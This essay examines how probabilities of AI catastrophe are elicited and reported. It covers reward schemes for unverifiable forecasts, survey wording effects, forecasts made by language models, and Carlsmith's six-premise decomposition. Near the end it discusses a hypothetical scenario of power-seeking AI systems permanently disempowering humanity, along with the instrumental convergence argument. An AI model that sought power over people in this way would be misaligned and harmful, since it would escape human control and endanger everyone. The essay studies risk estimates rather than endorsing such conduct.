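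People who expect disaster can bet on it if they are paid up front. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is effectively a loan, so its value to Yudkowsky depends on the rate at which he could otherwise borrow. At 2% above inflation, the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the world has at least a 35% chance of ending. At 5.5% or more, it is worth taking even if he thinks the chance is zero. So we can't infer his probability from the bet without knowing a good deal about his finances.

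Markets on smaller events that might come before a catastrophe can pay out normally. However, Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets cover only a small selection of popular questions and that people exploit loopholes in how the questions are settled. Loopholes would be a serious problem for a market on whether governments had handled AI wisely, because the result would depend so much on how "wisely" was defined.

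### Paying people to predict each other

When an organiser can't compare a forecast with what happened, she can compare it with other people's forecasts. The simplest way is to pay two people if they give the same answer. Lehmann describes a game of this kind in which two players label the same picture without communicating. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species, so the game collects common knowledge but loses what only an expert would notice.

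Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tried to improve on this by recruiting people with strong forecasting records. The organiser divides them into two separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close she comes to the median forecast of the other team. If she expects the other team to work hard and be accurate, her best strategy is to make her own forecast as accurate as she can. She also learns her score within days, even if the question is about 2100.

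Forecasters could instead settle on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. The paper's solution is to add one forecaster who always works hard, and to make sure the others know she is there. They can win only by matching her answer, so they have to do the work too.

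This solution requires everyone who works hard to arrive at the same answer, but people who have studied AI for years still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by orders of magnitude. A forecaster who tries to match the other team therefore has to guess which kind of expert is on it.

She may also know something that the other team doesn't. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. If t is her honest estimate, m is what she expects the others to say, and α and π are the importance she gives to truth and to the prize, her best forecast is

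f = (αt + πm)/(α + π)

The model assumes that an expert's own evidence is also her best guide to what the others will say. Her own estimate, t, then equals the answer she expects from them, m, and she reports what she believes. But an employee of an AI company may have seen alarming results from an unreleased system. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30%, expects the other team to say 8%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is (30% + 3 × 8%)/4 = 13.5%.

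Karger and colleagues propose large teams as the remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a given piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This works for the paper's example, an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for a confidential test result that nobody outside the company can find.

The paper also reports a randomised experiment in which 1,284 people, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 deaths, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the truth, and another could win them for being closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better and zero is the control group's mean, the median score was −0.53 in the group paid for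 truth, −0.52 in the group paid for matching the superforecasters, and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group paid for truth did slightly better than the group paid for matching.

So people can be nearly as accurate when they try to predict a good panel's forecasts as when they try to predict the outcome itself. But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for an accuracy prize, so participants had good reason to expect their forecasts to be close to the truth. Lehmann points out that this design differs from the original idea, in which two similar groups predict each other's forecasts. On questions about extinction, both groups would be guessing, and neither would ever learn the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament,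 because it had no better way to reward forecasts about 2100.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues, who invented the method, call its scores a "silver standard", inferior to the gold standard of comparing a forecast with what happened. They recommend asking both kinds of question where possible, and trusting the silver-standard kind only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict observable events.

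### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring method that doesn't reward people for agreeing with the majority. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Prelec called the method the Bayesian truth serum. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

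score = ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. The second is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. Prelec allowed the organiser to give the second term more or less weight, but with equal weights all the scores add up to zero.

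Suppose 100 researchers are asked whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 40% will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 26%, well below the actual 40%, so "yes" is surprisingly common.

| | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
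| Says yes | ln(0.40/0.264) = 0.416 | 0 | 0.416 |
| Says no | ln(0.60/0.713) = −0.173 | −0.105 | −0.277 |

If one of the 40 had hidden her fears and said no, she would have scored about −0.16 and not 0.416.

Honesty is the best strategy here because a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others believe. A researcher who believes the answer is yes should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, which makes it her best answer.

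Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if the sample is large, everyone else is honest, and respondents' expectations about the group differ only because of what they infer from their own opinions. AI researchers probably don't meet the last condition. Those who worry about extinction may spend their time with others who do, and some will have read surveys that others haven't. If the 40 worried researchers had predicted that 70% would say yes, and the other 60 had correctly predicted 40%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" would have been 50%. "Yes" would then have been rarer than predicted, with an answer score of −0.22 compared with 0.28 for "no", so the worried researchers would have scored higher by lying.

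A more basic objection to both methods is that they compare opinions only with other opinions. Prelec's formula can favour a minority view, but if all the researchers have accepted the same mistaken argument about AI, neither it nor reciprocal scoring will reveal the mistake. A reward can at most make people work harder on their estimates and report what they believe.

It isn't clear that the rewards achieve even that outside a few studies. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding answers that nobody can check. He found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are too complicated for participants to understand easily, and people who don't see why honest answers earn a higher reward have no extra reason to be honest.

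### The error in reporting LEAP's scenarios

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The institute can resolve this question by polling the panel then, whereas an agreed test of whether progress had been "rapid" would be hard to find.

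The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report and announcement presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The share of the panel expected to choose the rapid scenario is different from the probability that the panel will choose it. One panelist might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose it, while another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would reasonably answer 23%, but the first is certain that most of the panel will choose something else. Even a probability that the panel will choose the rapid scenario wouldn't be a probability that its description comes true, because the scenario could be the best match of the three without being a very good one.

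Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out both problems. In November 2025 the institute corrected the report and the announcement. The corrected version says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. One of the panel's forecasters had made the same mistake when describing the result, and took the error as evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

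### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish forecasts by language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford described under a slightly different name. AIRO began with four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute chose them for their high scores on an index of general capabilities, and took no more than one from each model family. Every week, each model does its own web searches and gives its probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

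The main question is about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and whose immediate cause is AI. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, so a model with a better record gets no extra weight. The LEAP experts answered a similar question in May and June 2026.

| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
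| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford gave a figure below 5% for 2050, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week. The models also disagree about 2050. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, and the other two fell in between. The median of the four is 6%, so the middle two must add up to 12%, and neither can be below 4.5%. The mean is 5.25%.

The main argument for trusting these forecasts is that AI systems do well on questions that people can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, includes questions about economic data and share prices as well as questions from prediction markets. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on it, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above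 the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for any AI system. Because models don't tire, the institute can also ask them about many dates and levels of harm every week, which no human panel would tolerate.

However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this test in 2024 and estimates how they would have done since. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more recent comparison from the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference so small that it could easily be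 chance. This supports the claim that AI systems are now about as good as skilled people on ordinary questions.

AIRO doesn't use the specialised systems that lead these rankings, though, and Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind them. All four of AIRO's original models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may well share errors. That would make their median less reliable than a median of four independent forecasts. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how dangerous AI appears to be.

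The models may also be repeating other people's estimates. Good Judgment notes that when an earlier model, GPT-4.5, could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. There is no useful market price for the end of civilisation, but a model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe will find the percentages that Hinton, Amodei and the LEAP experts have given. If it relies on them, we shouldn't count its forecast as separate evidence.

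Both AI systems and superforecasters have predicted AI progress badly. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI did so within months. When the institute asked each model to assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the top quarter of its own expectations, the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. If the models still underestimate progress, their forecasts of risk are probably too low as well.

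The questions used to test AI forecasters so far are also mostly short-range and rich in data, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out. AIRO's forecast for 2050 is neither short-range nor rich in data. Only 0.47 percentage points of its 6% risk fall before the end of 2030, so about 92% of the risk lies beyond the period for which these models have a record.

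## How wording and answer format change the number

The probability people give for the same event can depend on how the question is worded, whether they answer in percentages or odds, and how many possible outcomes are listed.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a very large effect of this kind in a public survey it ran alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. The 912 college graduates surveyed first answered in percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3%.

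The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It showed people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median probability of extinction was now 1 in 15 million, and of extinction caused by AI 1 in 30 million. The first answer had fallen from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the second had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

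Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. On one reading, the percentages were far too high. Many people seldom use numbers below 1%, so they may say 5% when they only mean "unlikely", and seeing a list of rare events reminds them how small a probability can be. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

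The other interpretation is that the list lowered the answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from it, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have wanted to say that extinction was very unlikely, in which case they would have picked the lowest number on any list.

The low answers are hardly more believable than the high ones. A chance of 1 in 15 million would make human extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than a given person dying from lightning. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years. Humans are more widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons, so a risk a thousand times lower seems implausible.

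The institute changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. A cleaner experiment would use four groups, one for each combination of unit (percentages or odds) and examples (rare events or common ones, such as the roll of a die). Researchers can also test formats on rare events with known frequencies, like deaths from bee stings. Karger said a project of this kind had found some formats more accurate than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then.

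One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most of them already had views on the subject, and on superforecasters, because they are used to thinking in probabilities. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% supports this, since it means at least half of them answered below 1%. But even a much weaker effect would matter, because lowering the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000 would give about 1 in 33,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on either group.

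### What AI researchers answered

The best evidence on how wording affects experts' answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round. The team emailed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

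The answers could be unrepresentative because 85% of researchers did not respond. The organisers tried to prevent this by offering each respondent $50 and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that the survey wouldn't especially attract people who feared AI. They also analysed the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This group's median probability for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the result is unlikely to be due to people who were already very worried about AI.

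Each respondent answered two of four questions about very bad outcomes. Everyone received the one about overall impact, which asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received one of the other three at random.

| Outcome | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
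| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Part of the reason is that people like round numbers and rarely choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median is 5% when 47% of a group answer at least 10%, but 10% when 51% do. The share answering at least 10% differs between the groups by only about four percentage points, which could be chance.

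AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk of something like extinction, however the question is worded. But all four questions asked for percentages, so they can't show whether researchers would have given much lower answers as odds. AI Impacts has other reasons to doubt that they would have. A researcher whose real guess was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they had had more time to compare the risk with other rare events.

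The last argument is weak, because people who consider a risk high have more reason to think about it. The first also assumes that people convert a definite guess into a percentage, whereas Khan seems to have used 15% to express optimism. The high answers are better evidence, because they make it unlikely that most researchers were hiding tiny probabilities, though they don't rule out a smaller distortion.

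The questions included disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes, and some respondents wrote that they had these outcomes in mind, so it would also be wrong to report the 5% as the probability of literal extinction.

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people. Half the respondents estimated the chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away (2057) for the first group and 17 years away (2040) for the second. The widely quoted date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups.

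An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about occupations. The forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to predict the automation of four jobs, including surgery, and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think about the hardest cases.

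Technical training doesn't protect researchers from giving inconsistent probabilities. The organisers had to discard at least one answer from each of 206 respondents because the stated probabilities fell over time, as if AI were more likely to reach a milestone within 10 years than within 20. These respondents were about 7% of those who answered such questions.

More recent forecasts of timing are hard to compare with the 2023 results because they use a different definition and format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median LEAP expert in 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition covers only non-physical work. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.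 The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (80% times 50%), and it reaches 50% around 2057.

Adding a condition to the question can also raise the number. In March 2026, 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimated the probability that "unimpeded" AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate after the event was 70% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The audience was probably worried already, so we can't say how much of this came from the word "unimpeded". But someone who expects governments to intervene could answer 70% and still have a low p(doom).

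### The pull of an even split

When people divide probability among several categories, they tend to start from an equal share for each and adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this tendency, called partition dependence, in 2005. As a result, the same outcome seems more likely when it is one of two categories than when it is one of five.

A simple way to model this is to treat the stated probability as a mixture:

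stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w/n

Here n is the number of categories and w is the weight a person gives to the even split. Suppose she really believes that extinction has a 1% chance, and w is 0.25. With five categories, she answers 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%. With only two, extinction or no extinction, the same belief leads her to answer 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 50% = 13.25%.

On ESPAI's question about overall impact, respondents divided 100% among five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". An even split would put 20% in each. Suppose a respondent gave one category 5%, and that this was a weighted average of the even split's 20% and her real belief. If the even split had a tenth of the weight, her real belief was (5% − 2%)/0.9, or about 3.3%. If it had a quarter, her real belief was zero.

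The direct questions about extinction had in effect only two categories, so partition dependence should have raised their answers. The table shows that they did attract more answers of at least 10%. This is a little surprising, because "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents judging it also had to assume that very powerful AI would exist. But the direct questions also described the disaster more vividly, which may have raised the answers too. If everyone had given a quarter of the weight to the even split, moving from five categories to two would have added 7.5 percentage points to every answer, yet two of the three medians didn't rise at all. Partition dependence may have affected the survey, but the results don't prove it, and they suggest that any effect was modest.

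Some forecasters clearly resist the pull toward an even split. The median LEAP expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance. The even split on a yes-or-no question is 50%, so someone who answers 0.3% can have given it a weight of at most 0.6%, which would account for the whole 0.3%.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), also used five categories. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi panel in late 2025. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Under the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophic harm a mean probability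 of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and hacking.

An even split would put 20% on "catastrophic", so partition dependence would pull answers towards 20%. An expert who believed that a risk had a 0.3% chance of becoming catastrophic would report 5.2% if she gave the even split a quarter of the weight. One of the study's headline findings is that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. This finding is less impressive because experts could have produced it while believing that some of these catastrophes were very unlikely.

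The 21.5% is different because it is above the 20% that an even split would give. If all the experts gave the even split the same weight, it would have lowered their average slightly. It could have raised the average only if sceptical experts relied on it more than worried ones did. Suppose half believed 2% and gave the even split half the weight, while the other half believed 32% and ignored it. The sceptics would say 11%, and the average answer would be 21.5%, even though the experts' beliefs averaged 17%. The experts can't all have simply split their points evenly, because that would have given an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, and theirs was 3.49.

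An analyst could avoid categories by asking each expert for quantiles, such as the number of deaths that she thinks AI has a 5% chance of exceeding. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats using simulations and data from 1,147 people. In the simulations, it finds that quantile questions can reveal how skilled a forecaster is. But quantile questions fix the probabilities in advance, and the 17-year gap in ESPAI shows that this can also change the answer.

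### Naming the causes, and saying "fifty-fifty"

A list of categories can also change an answer by reminding people of possibilities they would have missed. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this unpacking in a 1994 paper. One group of students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average answers added up to 73%. The correct figure was about 92%, so the longer list made people more accurate. A longer list can also make people overestimate a risk if each named cause seems plausible and nobody checks the total.

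The Delphi study named 24 risks. If these were independent, with a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of them and 5% for the other six, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single AI-designed pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Asking the same experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe would still have been useful. An answer of 30%, for example, would have meant that either the risks overlap heavily or the separate estimates are too high.

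Unpacking may also have affected answers to ESPAI's question about losing control of AI. The question described a specific way extinction could happen, which might explain why the answers were no lower than those to the more general question.

Some people also say 50% to mean that they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out in 1999. They wouldn't necessarily bet at those odds. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents believe that a catastrophe has a 2% chance, and the other ten say 50% because they don't know. The mean is 6.8%, while the median is still 2%. If the question has five categories, people with no idea would more naturally put 20% on each, which is harder to spot because it looks like a considered answer.

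### Comparing 21.5%, 62% and 0.3%

The Delphi study and LEAP seem to give very different pictures of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, in which experts considered both a fairly small disaster and an enormous one.

| | Delphi, dangerous capabilities | LEAP, major harm event | LEAP, AI catastrophe |
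|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years |
| Deadline | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 |
| Experts' answer | 21.5% (mean) | 62% (median) | 0.3% (median) |

Superforecasters put the probability of the major harm event at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

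The difference in deadlines is the easiest to adjust for. LEAP experts also gave a one in four chance that a major harm event, if it happens by 2050, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.62 × 0.25, or about 15% by 2031. This is approximate, because the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products, but it is close enough to compare with the other two figures.

The questions also use different death tolls. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi threshold of one million and 16 million times the 50-death threshold for a major harm event. Suppose the probability falls by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. To get from 15% at 50 deaths to 0.3% at 800 million, that factor must be about 1.7, which gives a probability of about 1.5% at one million deaths. LEAP experts didn't give this figure and might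 not accept the assumption behind it, but if the assumption is roughly right, the difference in death tolls accounts for a factor of about five in the gap between 0.3% and the Delphi answer.

The Delphi experts could also count $100 billion in losses, and so could LEAP's experts when they considered a major harm event. LEAP experts' probability for a single event that kills a million people *or* costs $100 billion should therefore fall between about 1.5%, their figure for a million deaths alone, and about 15%, their figure for a major harm event. It is likely to be nearer the bottom of that range, because most of the 15% probably comes from deaths. One plane crash can kill 50 people, which is enough to count as major harm, while hardly any industrial accident has cost $100 billion. If most of the 15% came from expensive events instead, the different thresholds would explain nearly the whole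 gap, since 15% is not far from the Delphi experts' 21.5%.

The rest of the gap may come from what the experts counted. LEAP asked about an event, but the Delphi experts rated harm over five years, so they could add up many smaller losses. For example, if AI progress is slow, LEAP experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. That is roughly $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI would cause only part of this, but an expert who added up AI's share over the five years could reach $100 billion without expecting any major disaster.

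The Delphi experts also considered harms not measured in dollars or deaths, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. The scale also had a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had to round up or down. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a general audience, puts the 10% figure for 18 risks in its headline and the definition of "catastrophic" further down. Someone who read only the headline could easily imagine a catastrophe much closer to LEAP's.

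The surveys also differed in how their answers were summarised and who took part. The Delphi figure is a mean and the LEAP figures are medians, so a few very worried experts could have raised the Delphi figure a lot but would hardly have changed the LEAP figures. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts volunteered for a survey about AI risks and rated only the risks they specialised in, which may have made them more worried than other experts.

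Answer format probably matters less here than any of these. In the example of sceptical and worried experts, the format added 4.5 percentage points to the Delphi average, and it could have added more only if the sceptics had leaned further towards an equal split. To measure the effect properly, researchers could give one panel the same threshold and deadline, then randomly assign half the experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm and the other half to give a single probability.

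## Breaking the question into steps

Instead of guessing the probability of a catastrophe directly, a forecaster can split it into steps that would all have to happen. She estimates the first step, then the second on the assumption that the first has happened, and so on, and multiplies her answers. Forecasters call this decomposition. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

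where the bar means "given". Suppose there is a 50% chance that the United States and China open talks on superintelligence, a 40% chance that they agree on a treaty if they talk, and a 60% chance that both ratify it if they agree. The chance of a ratified treaty is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but the result can still be wrong if the estimates are wrong or if the event could happen without one of the steps.

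### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The paper considers one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that then seek power for themselves. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

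| Premise, given the ones before it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
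| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings. He also thought humanity might recover from a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that starts with an accidental deployment. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. The 5% is therefore a low estimate even of the risk from power-seeking AI, and it covers only part of what most people mean by p(doom).

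In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six original probabilities in the report. Fairly small increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the product to 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

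### What the reviewers and superforecasters disagreed about

Open Philanthropy published probabilities from twelve reviewers of the report. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave one of the highest, at 65%.

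Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
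| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, although they almost agree about whether APS systems will be possible and agree exactly about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. They most need to discuss the third and fifth premises, which account for factors of 750 and 190. The other four premises together account for a factor of only about 14.

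One of Thorstad's main objections is to instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that no leading defence of this claim establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of AI takeover. Even if he is right, that doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because a claim can be true even though nobody has found a good argument for it.

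Someone can also give a low overall estimate and still be quite worried about what happens if APS systems are built. David Wallace, another philosopher, gave 2%, mainly because he saw only a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070. His other answers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment if the systems are possible, twice Carlsmith's 8.3%. Since AI has progressed faster than almost everyone expected, a reader today might well raise Wallace's first answer and keep the rest, and would then be more worried than Carlsmith was in 2021.

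The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They thought companies would quite likely be tempted to deploy dangerous systems, but that society would nearly always contain the damage. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and he considered the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics, on which they have no special skill. But replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would only raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

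### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Yudkowsky calls this an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone breaks an event into many steps, multiplies their probabilities, and gets an answer that is much too low. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

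The gap between 25% and 74% suggests that Silver hadn't properly assumed Trump's success in the earlier stages when he estimated the later ones, though Trump's victory alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong.

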